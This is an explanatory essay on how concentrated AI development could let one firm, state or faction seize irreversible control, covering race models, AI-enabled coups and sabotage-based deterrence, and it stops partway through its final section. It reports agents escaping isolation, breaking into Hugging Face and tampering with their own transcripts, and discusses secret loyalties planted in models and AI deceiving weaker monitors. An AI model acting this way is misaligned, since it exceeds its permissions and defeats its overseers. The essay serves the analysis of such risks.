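# Concentrated AI Development and the Risk That One Group Seizes Control

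## What capture means and what is said to drive it

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as the most competent people. Some also aim to build superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability at nearly all such work. Much AI safety research is about whether people could keep such systems under control. The debate over concentrated development is part of a smaller literature about what the people in control might do, assuming control is possible. Some researchers hold that building powerful AI in few projects, in secret and under pressure from rivals, makes it more likely that somebody seizes power permanently. Others reply that adding competitors makes accidents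 and theft more likely, and that one well-guarded project may be safer.

Capture means that one firm, state or faction gains control over a country or the world that others can no longer contest or reverse. A faction is a small group inside a firm or government that acts for itself and not for the institution. A coup that collapses within a week is not capture, and neither is a landslide election victory that voters can undo four years later. The condition that control cannot be reversed can be read strictly or loosely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a strict standard for what it calls permanent disempowerment, under which humanity must have lost both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of getting it back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) would count a stable global dictatorship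 among its "grand challenges" even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely. The looser reading is easier to apply, since nobody can show in advance that a regime will last forever.

Three invented cases show how capture could happen. Suppose a firm automates its own research, stops selling its best model and uses it to design and run factories that make armed drones. By the time the government moves to close the firm, the firm has the stronger force. Or suppose a state with a modest lead in AI gets into its rivals' military networks and finds their missile submarines. The rivals can no longer retaliate, so the state dictates terms to them. In a third case, the head of a national AI project and a few officials keep the newest model for themselves. They then have exclusive access, which means they can use a capability that everyone else lacks. They have the model plant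 a secret loyalty in the army's AI systems, a hidden disposition to serve their group while appearing to serve the users. The army's machines later take orders from the group.

### Neighbouring dangers

In all of those cases the AI does what somebody tells it, whereas in a loss of control, AI systems act against the wishes of everyone who is supposed to direct them. A small, recoverable example occurred in July 2026. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 of its AI agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Some of them coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. No one had ordered this, and it did not give anyone control of a country.

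*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) treats loss of control and capture as successive barriers. A state racing to superintelligence must first avoid a war with its rivals, then keep control of what it has built, and then survive the power that this control gives to a few of its own people. An AI that obeys perfectly will also obey a usurper, so progress on obedience alone makes capture easier. Conversely, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that nobody can dominate the world through AI without controlling the AI, so whatever raises the risk of losing control lowers the chance that any human group ends up dominant.

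Ordinary market power is milder than capture. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, defines power centralisation broadly enough to include the unequal distribution of AI's benefits. In its example, the three largest AI corporations amass data and sell it to a government, which uses it for surveillance. That would be bad, but it would not be capture as long as courts, voters and competition authorities could still act against the companies and the government. Lobbying also falls short of capture in this sense. Even when an industry gains a hold over the agency that supervises it, which economists call "regulatory capture", a new law or a new minister can loosen that hold.

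The boundary between market power and capture is not sharp. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe early leaders who use temporary influence to shape regulation, file patents on an unprecedented scale, and gain control of minerals and power-generation sites, until later entrants find it practically impossible to catch up. Market power like this starts to become capture once nobody is left who could effectively oppose the leaders.

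### From a lead of months to a decisive one

Strategic capacity is the AI models, computing power, staff and access that would let their holder overpower or outmanoeuvre others. Someone who steals a model but lacks the computers to run it at scale has far less of this capacity than the model's owner. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at research, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, assuming running costs are similar to today's.

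A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals if it chose to. The term comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), whose definition, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote it, requires advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The holder need not use its lead. *AGI and World Government*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a hypothetical moment when the first project to build AGI decides what happens next for the world. The project would also decide whether to hand power back, for instance by publishing its models.

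Those who think a lead of a few months could be enough to seize control usually point to automated AI research. I. J. Good described the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In a passage quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), he argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Parts of this loop are already running. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work done by AI alone, with people supervising only from a distance, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

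Better AI is like having more and faster researchers, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger. Economists summarise the balance in a number *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all of the research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, holds steady at exactly 1 and accelerates above it. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

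If two developers follow that curve three months apart, and progress runs at ten times today's pace, the gap between them equals thirty months of progress at today's pace. The follower is still only three months behind, but it faces a far stronger opponent. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a simple model in which each economy grows as *E*(*t*) = exp(*tⁿ*) and the leader is ahead by a time *c*. The ratio between the two economies is then exp((*t* + *c*)*ⁿ* − *tⁿ*). With *n* = 1, ordinary exponential growth, the ratio stays constant. With *n* = 2 and *c* = 1, the leader is about 20 times larger at *t* = 1 and about 150 times larger at *t* = 2, even though both economies follow the same path.

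Chan and colleagues themselves list frictions that could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as training runs, which can take three months or more. Computing power is the most serious of these. The limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if research experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody yet knows whether they must. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that researchers also have no agreed measure of how far AI research has been automated.

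A large lead might still not be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest picturing AI progress as a ladder of levels. Level 30 may dominate level 15 without dominating level 29, and theft or sabotage can keep a pursuer only one level behind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. These are good reasons to doubt that a state will capture the world, but much weaker reasons to doubt that a faction will capture its own country. Such a faction has to defeat its country's police, courts and army rather than neutralise a foreign nuclear arsenal, and a foreign rival with an equally good model may be unable to help those institutions resist. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) refers to "snap coups"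 by whoever controls a superintelligent system, and quotes the AI-enabled coups report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on a single person commanding millions of such systems.

### Rival pressure, secrecy and plurality

Rival pressure is the incentive to move faster or take more risk because a competitor might get there first. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another into doing the same. The belief that superintelligence might allow a takeover could set off a race, even if the belief is wrong. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a larger American lead over China would reduce the pressure to race, so speeding up now could make it possible to slow down later.

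Secrecy means hiding capabilities, plans or uses of AI, and the word is nearly useless until one says from whom.

Keeping AI development secret from foreign rivals makes copying and theft harder, but it can also backfire. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival whose spies get through will keep pace, while one whose spies fail may fear the worst and attack. Secrecy from the public causes harm more slowly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that legislation and public deliberation need time and transparency, and that a race leaves less time and gives reasons for secrecy.

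Unlike the press, government overseers may have the legal power to stop a project. A programme hidden from the public can still answer to a regulator or a committee with security clearance. Without such a body, nobody outside the project can order a halt. Developers can bring this about without lying. Chan and colleagues note that companies use their newest systems internally first, and that substantial automation of research could happen without outsiders seeing it.

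The last kind of secrecy is from colleagues. A faction cannot do without it, because the project's other engineers are the people best placed to notice a secret loyalty or an unexplained block of computing time, and to refuse to go along. A project's existence may be public while most of its own staff do not know what its best model is doing. In practice, the four kinds of secrecy overlap. Anything a developer tells the public also reaches its rivals, and a project that fears spies will limit what each group of staff can know. Measures aimed at a foreign enemy can therefore also keep everyone in the project's own country from learning what it is doing.

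Plurality is the presence of several independent holders of comparable capacity who are able and willing to resist one another. The number of projects does not measure it, because several companies give little protection if one is far ahead while progress is accelerating, or if they are evenly matched but all take orders from the same defence ministry. Forethought remarks that there is only one President, so the fewer projects there are, the more closely each will be tied to the government. Rivals also need to be able to see what is happening. A competitor's engineers could recognise a rigged model, but only if someone gives them access to it, and they would then need some way to act on what they find, such as a court that will hear them or a customer who can switch suppliers.

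### Two chains of cause and effect

The case against concentrated development links these factors in a causal chain. Rivalry provides a reason for secrecy and central command, secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing what is happening, and the lack of plurality leaves no one able to resist. Katzke and Futerman come closest to making the whole argument. They write that a superintelligence that emerged from a race would "necessarily be developed quickly, in secret, and without public input", and that it would give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. Each step in this argument needs separate support, a standard that Sienicki and Sienicki apply to causal pathways in general.

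Mathematical models of races address the first link by calculating how much risk a competitor accepts as rivals become more numerous or draw closer. Experiments and scenario exercises test whether people in that position behave as the models predict. History is the place to look for evidence on whether pressure then leads to secrecy and central command, and the atomic bomb is the obvious case. Even so, "necessarily" looks too strong. Forethought notes that competition also gives developers reasons to publish safety research and scrutinise each other's systems, and a monopolist can keep secrets too.

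The history of hidden nuclear and biological weapons programmes helps test the claim that secrecy removes witnesses, because it shows how long concealment can last and who ends it. Observation of AI developers in 2026 shows what they now disclose, and to whom. The proposed remedy is external inspection, in which people the developer does not control check its work, with access to models, computing records, staff or sites. Trials of such inspections provide evidence about how well they work. Inspections face a transparency-security trade-off, because one thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit.

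Statistics on coups can help test the last link in the argument, from a lack of plurality to a lack of resistance. Many governments keep armed bodies outside the regular army's command so that no single one can take power, a practice called counterbalancing, and the record shows whether it works. The comparison with AI is limited because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, even dictators have needed supporters who could abandon them, and loyal automated forces would end that dependence. Who could resist at all also depends on how strong and independent AI developers are now.

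The opposing argument also starts from rivalry, but it concludes that more competitors make AI development more dangerous. More competitors mean smaller leads, and developers with small leads neglect safety because they dare not pause. Miles Brundage, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), warns that rapid development is already leading to corner-cutting and could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or violent conflict. More competitors also mean more security systems that can fail, each with a smaller budget. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore proposes merging the leading Western projects, perhaps four of them, into one American-led partnership with a clear lead over everyone else, and concedes that this would concentrate power further. Forethought is less sure that this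 would improve security, because a single project would be harder to steal from but also a more valuable target.

Model theft reduces the risk in one chain and adds to it in the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat it as one of the things that stop a leader from pulling away, so it is a crude way of keeping more than one group in contention. In the opposing chain, it gives dangerous models to people with no reason for restraint. The effect depends largely on who steals the model, because a rival superpower with its own data centres could restore a balance, whereas a criminal group could not and would only be an additional threat.

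## Arguments for and against concentrated development

Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to cooperate. It notes that military coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the report, fear that AI will let a ruler do without soldiers.

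### Replacing the people a ruler needs

The argument depends on AI much more capable than any available when the paper was written. Such systems would outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and could also control robots. The paper estimates that by 2030 a developer could afford to run millions or even billions of copies, each working around the clock. It also cites a rough figure of $18 an hour for operating a humanoid robot, which mass production might reduce to less than $1. If these numbers are even roughly right, a ruler could replace soldiers and civil servants who refused to cooperate, and a general strike would be much less effective.

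One danger is AI that openly obeys the head of an institution, which can happen without anyone plotting it. Suppose an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but doesn't make clear which comes first when they conflict. Some of the robots will then carry out illegal orders. Similarly, a company might train its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction because managers think stricter rules would slow the work. Those AI engineers would go along with unethical requests that are not yet illegal.

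Secret loyalties are harder to create. Forethought judged in 2025 that putting one into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult because it would take a great deal of technical work. Automated research makes this easier. If AI systems do the development and answer only to the chief executive, there may be no human witness, and each compromised generation of models can help compromise the next. Outside auditors may be unable to find the problem if their own AI is weaker than the developer's.

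Exclusive access could be the earliest danger to arise, since it does not require any army or ministry to have adopted AI. A few people with sole use of a far better model would have better strategists, propagandists and hackers than everyone who might oppose them. They could also make the other dangers more likely by using the model to create secret loyalties that nobody else could detect.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that armies will replace soldiers with AI once it can do their jobs. Armies are cautious buyers, as the argument's proponents concede, and a half-automated army still contains people who can refuse orders. The proponents reply that military competition would speed up deployment, and that a usurper might need only part of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. Military competition also shortens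 the time available to check whom the robots will obey, even if nobody is racing to superintelligence.

### Concentration between projects and within one

Access to the best AI can narrow if fewer developers stay at the frontier. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups predicts that rising costs will push some out, and cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Automating research could let the first developer to achieve it move further ahead of the others. A government might also merge the remaining projects for security reasons. A leader could then extend its lead by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors, or lobbying for rules that hold them back.

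Access to the best models can also narrow within a single developer. When the report appeared, many employees could use the newest models with few restrictions, and the public got a more restricted version some months later. As models become more dangerous, developers will have good reasons to let fewer people use them, though a chief executive or head of state may be able to insist on an exemption. Automation would reduce the number of people with access further, because the researchers who needed it would no longer have jobs. In the extreme case, only a handful of people would have the best model, and no one else would know that such a capable model exists.

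These two kinds of concentration need not occur together. If four rival companies were each run by an unsupervised chief executive with an AI workforce, there would be plenty of competition, but any of the four executives might try to seize control. A single national project with thousands of human staff, overseen by a suspicious legislature, might be harder for one group to take over. Competition law could stop the four companies from merging, but it doesn't regulate who inside each company may use the model.

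Competition between AI companies can narrow or widen the gap between the models insiders can use and those available to outsiders. Companies have to sell good models to win customers, which keeps the gap small, but those that fear theft have to restrict access to their models, which widens it.

### Safeguards and who could remove them

Forethought recommends rules for how anyone may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and several independent bodies with enough power to defend them. Under its proposals, AI systems would obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty, and no single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup. Developers would log how staff use their models, let auditors examine the models and training data for hidden aims, and design security that applies even to the most senior executives.

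Armies should buy from several suppliers, and the AI those suppliers use in design has to come from different projects too. Three manufacturers offer no protection if all of them designed their robots with the same company's AI.

Sharing AI more widely makes it harder for one group to seize control, but it may also help terrorists. One proposal therefore treats each capability differently. Strategic advice would be widely available, while hacking ability would go first to people who defend critical systems. Military research would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee it. The proposal advises most firmly against letting exactly one actor have a dangerous capability.

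An obvious objection to these safeguards is that anyone strong enough to stage a coup may be strong enough to cancel the audits first. The paper accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but replies that a government cannot rewrite its contract with an AI supplier on its own, and that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. This is persuasive about opportunists. Against a determined leader, the rules and audits last only as long as somebody else has the power to insist on them, so they depend on the same division of power they are supposed to protect.

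Nobody has worked out, even in theory, how a robot soldier that refuses illegal orders should decide which orders are illegal. It may have to decide during a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts disagree.

### The case for a single project

Supporters of centralisation worry about what could happen without it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", a line quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. If he is right, losing to an authoritarian state, even by a few months, could mean indefinite totalitarian rule.

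Rendall and colleagues also quote Aschenbrenner's suggestion that the United States could "cash in" part of a big lead to gain time for extra safety work during an intelligence explosion. Under his plan, once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a promise of non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

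In the same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, made a similar idea its top recommendation. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* describes and criticizes the proposal. A government could run such a programme without creating a monopoly, by paying several companies to race. Merging the companies, however, would pool their chips and stop them racing one another.

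The second benefit is easy to underrate. Suppose the leading American companies are all about six months ahead of China and one month apart from each other. A merged project could spend all six months on safety, while a single company could spend only one before losing its place to a domestic competitor.

Another argument for concentration is security. A national project could have the protection that governments give their most sensitive secrets, and there would be only one project to guard. This matters for preventing misuse as well as for the race with China. Miles Brundage, in his chapter for Perry World House, warns that an AI system merely good enough to design a new pathogen will probably spread faster than safeguards do. In the same volume, James Fearon doubts that AI will let one great power dominate another, and expects the worst effects to come from individuals and small groups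 who gain access to weapons of mass destruction. Someone can therefore reject the idea of a decisive lead and still want fewer people to hold the most dangerous models.

### One project or several

"Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?", a rough research note from Forethought, examines these claims in terms of racing, power and information security. It tentatively concludes that Western projects should not merge, because the harm from concentrating power would probably outweigh the gains.

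A merger would remove competition between Western companies, but it might not reduce racing by much, because teams inside a large project can race each other. Regulation could also restrain separate companies without merging them. Pooling chips should lengthen the American lead over China, but China's response and the project's own inefficiency could offset this. China might merge its own projects or try to slow the American one, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made. A single American project would also probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas.

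Politics could also stop a merged project from using its lead, such as the six months in the example above, to pause. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it awkward to announce a pause while the project was ahead.

The effect on power is more predictable. A single project has no competitors to expose its misconduct. It also has no commercial reason to sell its best model, so everyone else has to use worse AI. The project's designers could require it to license its models to many companies and publish its risk assessments, and could forbid it to lobby. Forethought considers these measures less robust than real competition. A monopoly that stops licensing good models loses very little, because its customers have no rival to switch to. The people who could punish it may also be the ones who told it to stop.

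A merged project would probably be harder to steal models from, but it would also be a more valuable target. It's uncertain whether theft would be harder, because staff and buildings grow with size, and a very large project could offer thieves more ways in than several small ones combined. Attackers might also strike earlier, before its defences were ready. A merger would probably do more to keep models away from criminals than from China, which has the resources to get past stronger defences and would have more reason to try.

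Supporters of a merger can reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. Suppose four companies have equally good models, and each has a one-in-ten chance of having its model stolen in a given year. If the four risks are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A merged project would be safer even if being a more attractive target tripled its risk to 30%. This is a good reply if the weakest company is at the frontier, but less so if the stolen model is a year behind or if the government makes every company meet the same high standard, which would lower the risk at each of them.

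Nobody has measured any of these effects, and it is hard to say whether a merger would help or hurt security or relations with China. A merger would clearly concentrate power further, though it is uncertain by how much. That is a reasonable basis for leaning against a merger, but a weak one if American companies turn out to be cutting corners badly or if thieves are already stealing their models.

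A dominant project also raises a question of legitimacy that better design would not fully settle. Even if its leaders meant well and everyone benefited from their first decisions, governments and ordinary people would still live by the leaders' permission, as a slave does under a kind master. The leaders also might not stay benevolent. People behave decently partly because they need the goodwill of others who are about as powerful as they are. A group that needs nobody's goodwill lacks that pressure, and its position will attract people who want to be free of it. Two or three projects of similar strength would restore some of the pressure, unless they colluded.

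### Whether rivals would check one another

Open collusion to seize a country looks difficult. Two chief executives who planned it would each have to trust the other not to take sole control, and no court would enforce their agreement. Price-fixing cartels fall apart over much smaller temptations. But AI could make such a pact easier. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments to each other, and conspirators might be able to use the same means.

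Companies could fail to resist one group's attempt to seize control even without conspiring. They might all obey the same government, or each might keep quiet about a competitor's secrecy because it is secretive too. These failures seem more likely than a plot.

Forethought's coups report proposes that AI systems from different projects monitor each other in sensitive settings, to limit the damage that hidden loyalties in one project's systems could do. This would fail if one project were far ahead, because its systems could probably deceive weaker monitors. Someone would also need the authority to let one company's AI monitor another's. Even with several equally capable companies, the report finds a serious risk of a coup by executives or officials.

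### Deterring a monopoly by threatening sabotage

If a domestic merger and a foreign monopoly are both dangerous, a state might try to prevent anyone from gaining a monopoly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version of this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for superintelligence would try to derail it, first through covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Each side would know that the other was prepared to do this, so neither would make the bid.

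Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend AI deterrence against its critics. Their argument starts from the prediction that any superpower would act if a rival were turning a lead in AI into an irreversible advantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that for this to apply to China, Beijing would have to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. That would mean the Communist Party falling or China ceasing to be a great power.

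Under MAIM, states threaten to punish research, which is much easier to miss than the attacks that nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent. States can estimate roughly how much computing power a rival has, because advanced chips come from a few manufacturers and big data centres need a lot of construction and electricity. But as Brundage explains in his Perry World House chapter, they cannot tell from outside what the computers are doing. They may not even know whose computers they are, since one country can operate a data centre in another. A data centre used to answer customers' questions could look the same from a satellite when it begins to automate AI research.

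A state that cannot tell whether a rival's AI project is dangerous has two bad options. It can wait for better evidence and risk acting too late, or it can attack on suspicion and risk starting a war over a harmless project. Brundage suggests accounting for nearly all of a country's use of computing power. He also distinguishes threatening to punish a country for breaching agreed safety standards from striking pre-emptively where no such standards exist. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would be more defensible with both the accounting and the standards, but it would then closely resemble arms control.

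Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also observe that part of AI progress comes from better software and chips. Sabotaging a few large sites would not stop that progress, and eventually a state might not need the large sites. They conclude that deterrence could slow progress for a time but not halt it permanently. Sabotage may also get harder because a state-backed project could use its own AI to find and repair weaknesses, and if covert methods stop working, bombing is the only option left.

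Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over activity that appears harmless. They add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again if it could see an intelligence explosion under way. The threat of an attack is therefore most believable when rivals have clear evidence, which they would lack if the project were hidden.

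The threat of sabotage also gives a state reason to disperse its computers and let fewer of its staff know what the newest model can do, secrecy that would also help a faction trying to seize power. MAIM might therefore reduce the chance that one state takes over the world while making it easier for a small group to take over a state. IAPS treats the United States as a single decision-maker for simplicity, which rules out this problem by assumption. A Chinese threat to American data centres might restrain the American government, but it is less clear that it would restrain an official who planned to replace that government, or that Beijing would notice in time that only a few people were still using the best model.

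### Doubts about a decisive advantage

Deterrence by sabotage and the race to superintelligence both rest on the assumption that the winner of the race could dominate everyone else. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Aschenbrenner thinks the winner could dominate a nuclear power by using sensors guided by superintelligence to find its weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. LawAI is unsure whether he is right, and Fearon is much more doubtful.

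His argument in the Perry World House volume begins with the point that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and 7% of the population of the United States, and its economy is tiny compared with either, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An AI-driven economic boom would not change this, because being richer than North Korea has not helped anyone disarm it so far.

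To escape this situation, a superintelligent state would have to be confident of destroying or blocking nearly every weapon. Fearon thinks its opponents would have many ways to respond. If missile defence became perfect, they could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. A general could choose a plan by flipping a coin in private, and even a superintelligence could not predict the result without information it does not have. A disarming strike would also need an enormous number of things to go right the first time, without a realistic rehearsal. Even a brilliant weapon design has to be built in factories and used by armies, where people make thousands of small decisions and often disagree.

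Weisiger (2025) similarly argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI would probably bring military advantages, but that people easily overstate them and that arriving first would matter less than it seems. Rendall and colleagues object to Fearon's complaint that nobody can usefully define superintelligence because it is, by assumption, beyond our imagination. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They have a point, but it supports uncertainty about a decisive advantage more than belief in one.

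Fearon also argues that even if he has underestimated AI, and superintelligence would give its owner godlike powers, racing to build it would make little sense. No system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it. Anyone who wants to race has to believe that AI could overwhelm a nuclear-armed state but that a congressional committee could still supervise it. Someone could believe both, but would need to explain why the courts and the legislature could resist that power when a foreign army could not.

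Theft and copying make it harder to keep a lead. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI companies' security in 2025 was at about level two or three on a commonly used five-level scale, where level five means being able to withstand the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced states. They did not expect a quick fix to bring any company to level four. Rivals with ordinary customer access to a better model can also copy it by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Even without theft or copying, catching up may take less computing power than leading if each further gain at the frontier requires more than the last.

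These obstacles depend on how developers organise themselves. Competitors can distil a model only if its developer offers it to customers, so a developer can prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself. Theft is easier at security level two than at level five, and better security is one of the main reasons people give for merging projects. Leads may look short-lived partly because several companies sell their models and guard them imperfectly. A secret, well-protected monopoly would remove those conditions and might achieve the lasting lead that sceptics consider unlikely.

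### Whether racing protects democracy

People who want democracies to race assume that a democracy that wins will remain one. Aschenbrenner fears permanent totalitarian rule by China, but Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower dictators inside the United States. They say he also assumes that China would not start a preventive war while it was losing the race, and that it would then give in to pressure or the United States could disarm it without unacceptable harm. His plan also requires the American government to care about safety once it had won, and they think the current administration has given little sign that it would.

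Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the decision as a game between two states. They start with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might assume. They then lower the value of both states racing, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone, because it may not bring a decisive advantage. The numbers below are one state's payoffs, and the other state's are the same with the roles reversed.

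| One's own choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after the revision | 3 | 1 |

On the supporters' numbers, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy after the revision. That is true only if a dominant strategy must be strictly better in every case. In the revised table, racing and holding back score the same if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. A cautious government might well still choose to race.

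Much therefore depends on their further claim that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. The table gives a rough idea of how strong this effect would have to be. If the rival races with probability *p* when the state races and *q* when it holds back, the state's average payoff is 3 − 2*p* from racing and 3 − 3*q* from holding back. Holding back is better when *q* is less than two-thirds of *p*. If China would race with 60% probability when America races, American restraint would have to reduce that to below 40%. The two-thirds threshold is only illustrative, because the two authors rely only on the order of the payoffs, but it does show that restraint has to change the rival's behaviour quite a lot to be the better choice.

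There is some reason to doubt that countries are racing to build AGI or superintelligence. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. Rendall and colleagues write in 2026 that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were racing. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. As they acknowledge, this is evidence about what China does in public, and the public record would look much the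 same if China had a secret project.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether the United States should race if China were certain to race regardless. But they say racing has a drawback, because doubling the speed of development would halve the time researchers have to study the models at each level of capability before more capable ones replace them.

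## Mathematical models of AI races

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, each state can either race or hold back. Developers mostly choose something in between, such as how many weeks to test a model before using it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of that choice that is simple enough to solve by hand, and several later models extend it.

### A race between several teams

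In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

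Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with corner-cutting. If μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill and whoever skips the most precautions will probably win.

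Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so its chance of success would be slightly less than *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

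The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model with the same rule. With *e* = 0.2, a lead of 0.2 allows complete safety, but a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. If the teams are bitter enemies, with *e* = 1, the same lead allows a safety level of just 0.1.

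Extra teams are dangerous in this model because they shrink the lead. The average gap between the best two teams is μ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the whole range with two teams and a sixth with five. Averaging the leader's safety over all the possible gaps, with μ = 1 and at least two teams, gives

expected safety = (1 − (1 − *e*)^(*n*+1)) / (*e*(*n* + 1)).

With *e* = 0.2, the risk of disaster is about 19% for two teams, 26% for three and 39% for five.

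This result depends on every team drawing its capability from the same range, which gives each newcomer a fair chance of landing close to the leader. A newcomer far behind makes no difference, because the leader only has to worry about the runner-up. The model therefore supports merging companies that are nearly tied, but gives no reason to worry about a company two years behind.

### Adding capture

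"Success" in this model means that the AI is safe and profitable for the team that built it. A team that wins safely and then makes itself a dictatorship scores the same as one that publishes its results and seeks no power. Fear of capture can enter the model only through enmity, since a team that expects to live under the winner's rule will hate losing and take more risks to avoid it. Those risks can cause a disaster, but capture itself never counts as a bad outcome. A single team is therefore ideal in the model, because it has nobody to race and takes every precaution, which reduces the risk of disaster to zero.

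To illustrate how much this omission could matter, suppose that the chance of the winner seizing lasting control after a safe win is 60% with one team, 20% with two, 10% with three and 5% with five. These figures are invented, not based on data, and reflect the idea that rivals make capture harder and that the first rival helps most. If *r* is the risk of disaster and *k* is the chance of capture after a safe win, the total risk is *r* + (1 − *r*)*k*. The table gives this total for different levels of enmity, with μ = 1.

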